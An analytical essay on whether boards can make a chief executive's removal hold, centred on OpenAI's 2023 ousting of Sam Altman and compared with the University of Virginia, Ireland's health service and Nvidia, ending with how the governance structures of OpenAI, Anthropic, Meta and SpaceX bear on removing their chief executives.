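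Both sides could find support in the summary of WilmerHale's review. The finding about the announcement helps the former directors because it rules out the theory that they had a hidden motive. But WilmerHale may have meant only that they sincerely believed Altman had not been candid. The summary contains no finding on whether he had misled them, which was the main question people had been asking. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" hardly mattered, because a board may dismiss a chief executive even when his conduct does not require it.

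The finding on safety may be consistent with Murati's testimony about the safety board, though the two seem to conflict. The directors could have thought GPT-4 Turbo was safe and still objected to Altman misrepresenting what the lawyers had said. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers were paying $1,500 an hour, made a similar point at the trial. He testified that, assuming Musk's version of the facts was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

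Taylor said the later board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman rejoined the board. Taylor also said that the earlier directors had acted in good faith and that what happened was "simply a breakdown in trust". Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they had reason to hope that the review would support that deal. Sutskever, when asked, said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on their independence. The board also set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, which might have helped Murati and her colleagues had it existed in 2023.

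### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman had no chance to answer the accusations before the vote. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman rejected descriptions of him as dishonest, called his removal an "incredible betrayal", and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations. That is plausible, because the directors and Sutskever had taken care to keep them from him.

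On 18 May the nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their verdict and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither the jury nor any court has decided whether Altman was candid with his board.

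The sworn testimony is still the best evidence available, although most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati now runs a competing AI company. So does Sutskever, but he estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He had a strong financial reason not to damage Altman, so his confirmation that the memo expressed his real view at the time deserves extra weight. His admissions about the memo's faults also deserve extra weight, because they embarrassed him.

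### Why did the directors say so little?

There is very little evidence that lawyers told the directors to keep quiet, though people often assume so and it would fit the general pattern. WilmerHale interviewed "advisors to the prior Board", but OpenAI's summary does not identify them or describe their advice. The testimony made public so far does not seem to do so either. The only lawyer's warning that a director has described came from the company's side. Toner said in December 2023 that a lawyer for OpenAI had told the directors they would breach their fiduciary duties if the company fell apart, which she called an intimidation tactic.

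The announcement is weak evidence that lawyers did not strictly control what the board said. A cautious lawyer would probably have removed the phrase about candour, because the directors could have dismissed Altman without mentioning his honesty. Once they had published it, though, almost any lawyer would have told them not to elaborate. Legal advice is therefore a more plausible reason for their silence from Saturday onwards than for the wording of Friday's announcement, though this is still a guess.

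The evidence better supports the view that the directors were protecting their sources. Sworn testimony establishes that most of the screenshots came from Murati and that Sutskever feared a leak. Hagey reports, based on interviews rather than sworn testimony, that the directors felt they could not reveal Murati's role and had counted on her to calm the staff. This would explain much of what happened over those five days, because answering Murati's demands for evidence in front of her colleagues would have meant revealing that she had supplied it.

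But the directors could have protected Murati without staying completely silent. They knew from their own experience about the launch of ChatGPT, the two missing safety approvals and the false report of McCauley's opinion, so they could have described any of these without mentioning her.

The directors may have given no examples because any single one would have looked like the whole case. Toner and Sutskever both testified under oath that the case consisted of many small things, and Toner said there was no single cause. Neither seems to have testified that this was why the board gave no examples, but it is a reasonable inference. When Toner gave examples in 2024, critics considered them one at a time and found most of them weak. If the directors had said they were dismissing the head of the world's best-known AI company because he had not told them about a product launch a year earlier,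 most people would have thought them petty.

Sutskever's sworn testimony is direct evidence that the board was inexperienced, but he was explaining why the process was rushed, and nobody asked him whether inexperience also explained the board's silence. WilmerHale found that the directors gave key stakeholders no notice and did not expect the removal to destabilise the company, which also suggests inexperience. Directors who expected little reaction from the staff would have had little reason to prepare an explanation for them. Some of the directors were more experienced than others. D'Angelo had run Quora for years, and McCauley had been on OpenAI's board since 2018. But none of them had ever removed a chief executive as popular as Altman, and few directors anywhere have.

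Inexperience explains the board's conduct on the first day better than it explains what came later. By Monday the directors knew how strongly the employees felt and what they were asking for, yet they still produced nothing in writing. By then they also had the problem that much of their evidence would not have held up once the people it described responded. If the directors had released the memo, Kwon, Lightcap and Brockman could each have said that nobody had asked them about the passages that concerned them, and some of the claims might have been discredited within hours. Murati, the main source, was by then working for Altman's return.

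Sworn evidence strongly supports the claim that the directors checked their case poorly, but it does not show that they were wrong about Altman. Murati, Sutskever and Toner each testified about something they experienced themselves, and their accounts are similar. Altman denies that he meant to deceive anyone. On the evidence now public, the directors had reasonable grounds to stop relying on what he told them, but they had not done the work needed to prove it to 700 people who wanted him back.

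## Does a fuller explanation make a removal hold?

A fuller explanation seems to do less than one might expect to keep a removed chief executive from returning. In November 2026 Nvidia's directors had a specific reason for parting with their chief executive, who had admitted the conduct, but they took him back eleven days later. In the same month the board of Ireland's health service dismissed Anne O'Connor with hardly any public explanation, and she did not return.

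### How researchers identify a dismissal

Boards seldom say plainly that they have dismissed a chief executive, so researchers need rules for inferring it. Many studies use the rule from Robert Parrino's *CEO Turnover and Outside Succession* (1997). It counts a departure as forced if press reports say that the board fired the chief executive, or that he or she left under pressure or over a policy disagreement. It also counts most other departures of executives under 60 as forced, unless the company cited death, ill health or a new job, or announced a retirement at least six months ahead. Under this rule, a 58-year-old who leaves abruptly to spend time with family counts as fired, while a 61-year-old whom the board quietly pushed out counts as retired unless the press reported the pressure.

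Richard Gentry and colleagues (2021) built an open alternative, described in *A database of CEO turnover and dismissal in S&P 1500 firms, 2000–2018*. They used press reports and company filings to separate dismissals for poor performance from dismissals over legal or personal conduct. They also published notes on individual cases, so other researchers can dispute their judgments. But they had to rely largely on what companies and reporters disclosed.

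In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen ignored the official reasons for departures and estimated how many would not have happened if the company had been doing well. Their estimate was between 38% and 55%, far more than earlier studies had labelled as forced. So many boards probably never explain a removal, because they don't officially describe it as one. Presenting a removal as a retirement may also be the most reliable way to make it hold, since supporters have little to campaign against once the executive has publicly agreed to retire.

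Boards rarely fire chief executives openly. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor reports that large American companies fired about 2% of their chief executives a year between 1970 and 2006. His model matches that rate only if the average board acts as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this to directors' reluctance to remove someone, and estimates that shareholder value would rise by 3% without it. These estimates depend on the model, because nobody can directly observe what a board thinks a dismissal would cost. If he is right, though, an open firing is some evidence that the directors had a serious reason.

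A board can announce its reason for a removal more easily when the reason is misconduct. The consulting firm Strategy& found that ethical lapses accounted for 39% of forced departures at the world's 2,500 largest listed companies in 2018, and poor financial results for 35%. It is not obvious where a removal based on distrust, with no provable act behind it, would fit in such a count.

### How share prices respond

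Investors do not react consistently to a change of chief executive. *Stock Prices and Top Management Changes* (Warner, Watts and Wruck, 1988) detected no average effect on share prices on the day of the announcement. *Managerial Succession and Firm Performance* (Huson, Malatesta and Parrino, 2004) found that prices rose on average, and that companies whose shares rose more tended to improve more afterwards. An average can hide opposite reactions, because losing a bad manager is good news but a sudden dismissal may mean the company has an undisclosed problem.

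Investors become less certain after a change of chief executive. In *The Impact of CEO Turnover on Equity Volatility* (2005), Clayton, Hartzell and Rosenberg studied 872 changes between 1979 and 1995. Share prices fluctuated more after a change, even when the old chief executive had left voluntarily and an insider took over, and the increase was larger after forced departures.

These studies compare forced departures with voluntary ones, not explained departures with unexplained ones. That second comparison would be hard to interpret. A board with proof of expenses fraud can announce it, while a board with a vague pattern of evasions, or a problem too damaging to disclose, will say little. If shares fell further after unexplained departures, nobody could tell whether investors disliked the silence or had correctly guessed the reason for it. The SEC's abandoned proposal to make companies disclose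 why an officer left would have been a useful test, because it would have changed what boards announced without changing much about why they dismissed people.

### Virginia's ten reasons

On 8 June 2012 Helen Dragas and Mark Kington, the two leaders of the University of Virginia's board, told President Teresa Sullivan that they had the votes to remove her. She agreed to resign. The announcement two days later surprised almost everyone on campus. Sullivan wrote of a "philosophical difference of opinion" with the board, and Dragas said that the university had to change faster. The full board had never met to discuss removing Sullivan. Dragas had gathered support from the other members in separate conversations.

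Professors wanted to know what Sullivan had done wrong. The faculty senate voted no confidence in the board, and most of the deans asked for her reinstatement. The student newspaper obtained emails in which Dragas and Kington had sent each other articles about online teaching, and many readers concluded that the board had removed a president because of something it had read in the press.

On 21 June Dragas published a much longer explanation of the same decision, but it persuaded very few people. She listed ten challenges facing the university, including falling state funding, online teaching and faculty pay. Most of these challenges faced any American public university, and Dragas did not say how Sullivan had handled them badly. Sullivan had raised many of them herself in a memo to Dragas in May.

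The next day Virginia's governor, Robert McDonnell, said he would ask for the whole board's resignation unless it settled the matter at its next meeting. On 26 June the board, including Dragas, voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan. McDonnell reappointed Dragas to the board three days later.

The longer statement may have failed because it came eleven days late, when most people had already taken sides. But it also gave no example of a failing by Sullivan, and the board may not have had one. Dragas seems to have disagreed with her about how fast the university should change, and nobody had caught Sullivan misleading the board. A board may remove a president over strategy, but it then has to persuade people that its own strategy is better, and most of the faculty preferred Sullivan's. OpenAI's directors had examples but did not use them, so the failure of Dragas's statement is only weak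 evidence about what publishing those examples would have achieved.

### Ireland's "firm grip on operations"

The Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health service, appointed O'Connor in March 2026, and its board voted unanimously on 19 November to remove her. Neither the board nor the health minister, Jennifer Carroll MacNeill, gave a reason on the day the news broke, according to The Irish Times' *Government faces questions over shock removal of HSE chief Anne O’Connor* (2026). The board published a statement the next day. According to The Dublin Channel's summary, the board had set O'Connor objectives, formally reviewed her progress in June and October, and judged her overall performance rather than any single incident. It had told her the reasons, as the law requires, but did not make them public.

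O'Connor promised to challenge the decision "as vigorously as possible", according to the Irish Examiner's *Taoiseach says HSE board's decision to sack Anne O'Connor was 'unanimous'* (2026). By 26 November she had instructed solicitors. The prime minister, Micheál Martin, told parliament that he was "not in any position" to endorse the decision, according to The Irish Times' *Support for HSE board dwindles after sacking of Anne O’Connor* (2026).

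In a letter, Anne O'Connor's side argued that her dismissal was unlawful, broke her contract and denied her fair procedures (The Irish Times, *Explosive claims in Anne O’Connor letter to prompt inevitable questions*, 2026). Her side also alleged that Carroll MacNeill had been unhappy that another candidate did not get the job. Carroll MacNeill says she did not involve herself in the dismissal.

The board had set out its reasons in a letter dated 23 November, which does not seem to have become public until the following week. It wrote that it expected a chief executive to have "a firm grip on operations". At a parliamentary hearing on 2 December, the committee's chair, Pádraig Rice, pointed out that Carroll MacNeill had stressed "operational grip" in her own letter of 26 May. He called the language identical and said both letters also raised problems with briefings. David Cullinane, an opposition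 member, told the board's chairman, Ciarán Devane, that the minister had been "central to this from start to finish", according to Cork Independent's *TDs* (2026). Devane told him he did not recall O'Connor raising concerns about the minister's involvement in operations.

When the board gave its reasons, people began a second argument about whose reasons they were. The board should have expected this after using a politician's phrase. But the shared wording is weak evidence that Carroll MacNeill caused the dismissal, because a minister and a board who watch the same hospitals may well have the same complaint.

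A lack of grip is also very hard to prove or disprove. At the end of October, O'Connor sent the board a document about the time and resources she needed to fix "longstanding problems". She says the board then told her it was there to support her, according to *Anne O'Connor told HSE board in October time and resources needed* (The Irish Times, 2026). If so, the directors either changed their minds within about three weeks or had not been frank with her.

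Research on companies gives some reason to take her defence seriously. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan studied 3,365 departures between 1993 and 2009 and found that boards fire chief executives partly for things the executives can't control. The chance of a forced departure doubled when an industry's performance fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile. Directors who judge "overall performance" may make the same mistake without realising it, and outsiders can't check this from a general statement.

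On 3 December, The Irish Times' *HSE accelerated O’Connor’s sacking over Cork hospital row* (2026) also cast doubt on the board's claim that no single incident lay behind the dismissal, reporting that a dispute over Cork University Hospital had hastened it. Both accounts could be true, since months of dissatisfaction can make a dismissal likely and one dispute can determine when it happens. But a board that denies there was an incident encourages reporters to look for one, and it looks evasive if they find one.

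The legal dispute was over by then. McNally reported that Devane resigned on 1 December, the day of the apology to O'Connor. Carroll MacNeill called how the board had carried out its decision "flawed" and accepted that she "should have sought more clarity". Her full statement is in the Tuam Herald's *Health Minister says she "should have sought more clarity"* (2026). O'Connor received a settlement, and an interim chief executive took over.

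The Irish board apologised for how it had dismissed O'Connor, its chief executive, but did not take her back, and its chairman also left. In Virginia the president returned and the head of the board stayed. The Irish board had explained itself about as poorly as Virginia's, so the quality of the explanation can't account for the difference.

The people who objected in Ireland had less power to reverse the decision. O'Connor had led the health service for only eight months, and its doctors and nurses could hardly threaten to follow her to a rival. The government could press the board, but the minister had complained in May about a lack of grip, so she had little reason to demand O'Connor's return, whether or not she had any part in the dismissal.

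### Nvidia's admitted misconduct

On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence had linked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, to Alice Huang, a former executive of a cloud computing company in Singapore. Some officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. Nobody has proved this allegation. China has dismissed it, and there is no public evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly helped Chinese intelligence, according to Hanson (2026) in *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*. The US attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had not determined whether Alice Huang was a spy.

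On 8 November [name to be verified] admitted to employees that he had had an affair. The board opened an independent investigation but announced that it had "confidence in [name] and his leadership team". Reports of further affairs followed, including one with an executive who reported to him. Three days after declaring its confidence, the board accepted his resignation.

NVIDIA announced Huang's departure on 12 November without giving a reason, and thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". The board became more specific five days later, after Huang publicly offered to return. The new chairman, Harvey Jones, told analysts that Huang had "voluntarily resigned" after the disclosure of personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. He said the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate Huang. Jones refused to take questions about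 the circumstances, and Hanson noted that none of the eight analysts on the call asked about Huang by name.

No public document establishes whether the directors asked Huang to resign. On 11 November The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the board was preparing to oust him (CNA, *Nvidia is preparing to oust CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). A source told Reuters that the directors were meeting that day to decide whether to do so (AsiaOne, *Nvidia board meets to decide CEO Huang's future*, 2026). The New York Times later reported that President Trump had urged Huang to stay before the board accepted his resignation (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Board Accepted Huang's Resignation*, 2026).

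Within a week of leaving, Huang offered to come back, so he probably hadn't wanted to go. He most likely resigned because he expected the board to remove him if he didn't. It is still unknown whether any director asked him to resign. Parrino's rule would classify this as a forced departure because of the press reports. Without those reports, he would count as having left voluntarily because he is 63.

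Nvidia's directors therefore had nearly everything that OpenAI's had lacked, but they still gave way. They could cite specific conduct that had broken a written code, and the executive had admitted to it. They also had an experienced finance chief, Colette Kress, ready to take over, and could report record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion.

Peck (2026) reports in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Huang's departure had pushed the stock market into a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent high. Current and former employees, investors and Elon Musk signed a petition for his return. Trump said he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly", but would not confirm a Semafor report that he had dialled into one of its meetings. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he told CNBC, as quoted by Huamani and Madhani (2026) in *Nvidia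 board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. It announced that, after a series of discussions, it was "satisfied" with his "candor and ability", and that information from senior US officials had made it confident he posed no national security risk (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move*). Jones had cited only personal conduct when explaining Huang's departure. The new statement suggests that the directors had also wondered whether Huang was telling them everything. If so, they had not disclosed this concern, and first mentioned his candour publicly when they vouched for it.

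Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher, at $165.57. The company has roughly 24 billion shares, so the rise added about $1 trillion to its market value, five thousand times the $200 million in Taylor's model. Some of the rise may have come from the government's assurance about national security rather than Huang's return, and the price was still 31% below its October high. Even so, few directors have ever faced such a large and visible financial cost for keeping someone out.

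In *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (CBS News, 2026), one governance expert said that rehiring Huang showed a "lack of courage". *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (The Business Times, 2026) likewise describes the directors as doing little to counter Huang and his allies. A director could answer that the board's duty was to shareholders, who had just shown how much they valued him. That is a reasonable defence of the outcome but a weaker one of the timing, because the board took him back before announcing any findings from its own investigation.

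Huang himself had admitted "serious mistakes", so his supporters did not need to dispute what he had done. They thought it mattered less than having him run the company, and the board could not have won that argument by publishing more details of his affairs.

### How little four cases can prove

| Case | Reason the board gave | Main pressure on the board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Virginia, 2012 | The university must change faster, then a list of ten challenges | Faculty revolt and the governor's threat to replace the board | Reinstated after 16 days |
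| OpenAI, 2023 | Lack of candour, with no example | Staff threatening to move to Microsoft | Reinstated within five days |
| Irish health service, 2026 | Overall performance, with no single incident | Parliament, the press and a threatened lawsuit | Removal held, but the chairman resigned |
| Nvidia, 2026 | None at first, then conduct that broke company rules | Falling share price, supporters and the US president | Reinstated after 11 days |

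A specific and admitted reason does not guarantee that a removal will hold, as Nvidia's directors discovered, and a removal can hold without one, as O'Connor's did. These modest conclusions are fairly safe, because a single case is enough to support each.

These cases can't show how much a good explanation improves a board's chances. Boards hardly ever reinstate a chief executive they have removed, yet three of these four did, and the reversals are largely why people remember these cases. When a board explains itself well and its staff accept the decision, news coverage ends in a day or two. Anyone who studies only famous reversals will therefore underestimate how much explanations can help.

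In some less dramatic cases, by contrast, the board gave a specific reason and the removal held. In 2010 the board of Hewlett-Packard forced out Mark Hurd and said that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports. Investors admired Hurd, the shares fell by about 8% on the next trading day, and Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, publicly ridiculed the directors, but Hurd did not return. In May 2025 the retailer Kohl's dismissed Ashley Buchanan for cause, explaining that an investigation by outside lawyers had found undisclosed conflicts of interest in deals with a vendor. His removal also held, as did Easterbrook's at McDonald's, where the board had named his misconduct.

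But none of these boards faced employees ready to follow the chief executive out, as OpenAI's did. Buchanan had run Kohl's for less than four months. Hurd was popular on Wall Street, but many employees resented his cost cuts and would not have followed him to another company. Measuring the effect of an explanation would require many removals of equally popular executives, some explained in detail and some not. So few boards openly dismiss a popular chief executive that nobody is likely to assemble such a sample soon.

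### Would examples have saved OpenAI's decision?

OpenAI's employees complained in their letter that they had seen no evidence, and Murati, Nadella and Shear all asked for reasons. At least some of these people probably did want an explanation.

An example might also have worked without convincing most of the staff. The revolt resembled a bank run, in which people withdraw their money mainly because they expect others to. An engineer who thought most colleagues would stay had little reason to threaten to leave, but one who expected 700 of them to go to Microsoft would not want to be left behind. If the directors had published a solid example on Friday evening, it might have made enough people hesitate over the weekend to stop the revolt from growing. By Monday, when the letter was circulating and Microsoft had announced a place for Altman, the same example would have had far less effect.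 Dragas's list in Virginia came similarly late.

The best evidence that a fuller explanation would not have made the removal hold comes from the two employees who knew the board's case best. Murati, the memo's main source, and Sutskever, its author, both signed the letter. Sutskever testified that he had wanted to save the company. He did not say he had stopped believing what he had written. If Sutskever signed after writing 52 pages of examples, one or two examples would probably not have stopped engineers who liked Altman and had never doubted him from signing. This is strong evidence about how employees would have reacted on Monday, but weaker evidence about Friday, when the company did not yet seem to be in danger.

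Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. When the board removed him, OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. Suppose an employee hoped to sell $1 million of shares and thought the sale was 50 percentage points more likely to collapse without Altman. She would expect his absence to cost her $500,000 on average. Learning that he had overstated a safety panel's approvals would not change that figure, though it might change how she felt about the loss. Signing the letter was also fairly safe, because Microsoft had said it would match the pay of any employees who joined it.

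Some employees had other motives. OpenAI had recruited people partly on the promise that a nonprofit board would put its mission ahead of profit, a promise Nvidia never made to its engineers. Employees who had joined because they worried about dangerous AI might have cared a lot that their chief executive had misinformed the board about safety, but nobody knows how many of them there were. If the directors needed half of the roughly 770 employees to refuse to sign, they had to change the minds of more than 300 people in a weekend.

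Microsoft might have been easier to interest in a fuller explanation than the staff. It could do little with a general charge that Altman lacked candour, especially after the managers had ruled out malfeasance. But OpenAI ran the safety panel in Hagey's account jointly with Microsoft, so evidence that Altman had misreported the panel's decisions would have given Nadella a reason to ask whether anybody had misled his own company. He might still have decided that keeping OpenAI working mattered more to Microsoft than finding out.

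Later events also suggest that examples have limited effect. Toner's interview, two books and days of sworn testimony have made most of the board's case public, and Altman is still chief executive. Several safety researchers left in 2024, and some criticised the company when they went, but no revolt like that of November 2023 followed. The comparison is imperfect, because the examples came out over two and a half years, to people who had mostly chosen their side, and employees who lost faith in Altman could leave one at a time without a public letter.

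More detail alone would probably not have saved the board's decision. Too many people stood to lose money or colleagues if Altman stayed away, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Publishing one checked example of a false statement by Altman on the first evening would have improved the odds somewhat, perhaps more than anything else the directors could have published. It might also have strengthened their position in the negotiations that followed, in which they gave up three of their four seats and agreed to Altman's return before anyone had investigated him. With the example already public, the directors could more easily have insisted that the investigation come first, or that OpenAI publish the full report.

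## Can the boards of AI companies remove their chief executives today?

The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic can remove their chief executives by an ordinary vote, and neither chief executive alone can replace the directors afterwards. At Meta and at SpaceX, which owns xAI, a removal would last only if the chief executive accepted it, because Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control most of the votes that elect directors. At all four companies, the directors would first have to discover that something was wrong, and dishonesty about safety is unusually hard for them to detect.

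### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The company is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns only 26% of it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) but also holds a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, these shares give the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The shares also give the board the power to remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so someone else may be able to remove them too.

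This creates two ways to remove Altman. The company's board can dismiss him, as a Delaware board can dismiss any officer. If it refuses, the foundation's board can replace the company's directors with people who will dismiss him. The second way adds little, because the two boards have mostly the same members. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, pointed out that only one foundation director, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed a second such director, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control.

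Kolter and Christiano's two extra votes on the foundation's board can settle only a very close dispute. Suppose nine people sit on both boards and split five to four in favour of keeping Altman. Kolter and Christiano could turn that into six to five for removing him. If the nine split six to three in his favour, he would stay even if both voted to remove him.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for not objecting to the restructuring. Delaware News (2025) lists the foundation's power over the company's directors first among Delaware's. California's memorandum also requires the company to have a majority of independent directors. The foundation must approve any new shares that carry a vote in director elections, and must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to losing its sole right to appoint directors. OpenAI therefore can't give Altman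 the kind of shares that protect Zuckerberg without the foundation's approval and notice to California, but it can dismiss him without notifying anyone.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it, according to Stokel-Walker. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had met no resistance. This is encouraging, but a chief executive would find a delay much easier to accept than his own removal.

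On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It is unclear whether this rule would cover the dismissal of a chief executive who had misled them about safety. If it did, they would have to ignore a collapse in the share price, which they could take into account if they treated the dismissal as an ordinary management decision. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI has never publicly explained what counts as a safety and security issue. The 2023 dismissal might not have counted, because WilmerHale found that product safety was not the reason for it.

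In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Not For Private Gain notes that both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This gives them a reason to dislike disruption, though it doesn't make them loyal to Altman. OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain wants it to confirm that the foundation will keep its powers. One expert told Fortune (2026) he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement to get a better price.

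### How high-vote shares defeat a board

Suppose Brandt founded the scanner company that dismissed him and owns 150 of its 1,000 shares. If each share carries one vote, he can do little about his dismissal, because the other shareholders have 850 votes.

If each of Brandt's shares instead carries ten votes, he has 1,500 votes and everyone else together still has 850. On Monday, five of the seven directors vote to dismiss him. On Tuesday, he removes all five by signing a written consent, which Delaware allows in place of a shareholders' meeting unless the company's charter forbids it. He elects five friends, who reappoint him on Wednesday. He could do this even if the old directors had excellent evidence and every other shareholder agreed with them, and he would need only 91 of the 1,000 shares.

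Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. His shares carry ten votes each, and in 2025 he had about 60% of the votes while owning roughly 13% of the company. Musk also holds a majority of the votes at SpaceX. Directors at both companies can still advise them, refuse to approve a transaction or resign in protest. But directors have little reason to try to dismiss a chief executive if they expect to be replaced the next day.

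Founders' control has become common. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. He cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may only mean that founders of very promising companies can demand more votes. Founders' control can also be defended on safety grounds, because a founder who can't be outvoted can delay a dangerous product without fearing shareholders, though that founder can also release it without fearing the board.

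### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, which became a listed company on 19 November 2026, divides control between its founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. Stokel-Walker puts that majority at four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. They choose their own successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

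The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly. According to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees would have to persuade the directors they elected to remove him, or replace those directors.

The seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The share counts that Lichtenberg reports suggest that the founders together own only about 10% of the company.

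Brandt's ten-vote shares would lose their majority if his company sold enough new stock. The votes on Anthropic's Class F share grow to match whatever the company sells:

| Voting arrangement | Founders' special votes | Votes on all other shares |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's 150 ten-vote shares, with 850 ordinary shares | 1,500 | 850 |
| The same, after a sale of 1,000 ordinary shares | 1,500 | 1,850 |
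| A share like Class F, with 1,000 ordinary shares | 1,004 | 1,000 |
| The same, after a sale of 1,000 ordinary shares | 2,008 | 2,000 |

But Anthropic's founders can't use the Class F share to remove the directors the trust elects. If those four directors voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three opposed it, he would lose his job, and the founders could not reinstate him with that share alone. They could still keep him on the board.

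Directors elected by the trust would have a four-to-three majority only if every seat were filled, and in early October one was empty. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who had elected each director. The trust had elected three, and had not replaced a fourth who resigned in May. The others were Amodei, his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The three directors elected by the trust could not have removed Amodei without the support of another director, because a three-three tie is not a majority. The chief executive normally broke ties, though not when he had a conflict of interest.

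Other people may be able to override the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), lawyers who had worked on the trust's design explained that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. Before Anthropic's S-1 filing appeared, Fortune reported the law professor Jesse Fried's argument that this power usefully restrains the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new terms as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's staff have a formal role in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave. Trustees who supported a dismissal would then have to convince the employees as well as the directors.

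The founders' share disappears once the group that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, so dismissing one founder would not end their control. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Shareholders will be unable to vote out all the directors at once, which may help a future board stand by a dismissal that angers investors.

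Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the five trustees. He has a point, though every board depends on its members' character in this way. Trustees with no shares can ignore a falling share price, but they hear about the company mostly from the people they may need to remove.

### Making a removal last

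OpenAI's board had the legal power to keep Sam Altman out, but it gave way within five days under pressure from employees and investors. Other AI companies' boards would face similar pressure.

The strongest pressure on a board would probably come from employees who own shares and could join a competitor, as it did at OpenAI in 2023. After a listing, these employees can quickly see in the share price what a dismissal costs them. Reuters reported that Anthropic was expected to be valued at $1.5 trillion, so a 10% fall would reduce its value by $150 billion.

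OpenAI's foundation would also lose money if the company's value fell. Not For Private Gain values the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a 10% fall would cost it about $20 billion that it could have given away. A director could therefore sincerely believe that keeping a dishonest chief executive was better for the charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

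Investors without votes still have influence. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares in Anthropic, but they also supply it with computing power. Anthropic's filing revealed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at about $800 billion, presumably because he counts other contracts as well. A company with such large bills can't risk a month in which customers hesitate and engineers leave. A supplier that preferred the old chief executive could show it without breaking a contract, by delaying the next one or by offering jobs to departing staff, as Microsoft did in 2023.

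Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Dismissing a chief executive is a harder test because it is more difficult to reverse than a pause, after which the model can be released the following month.

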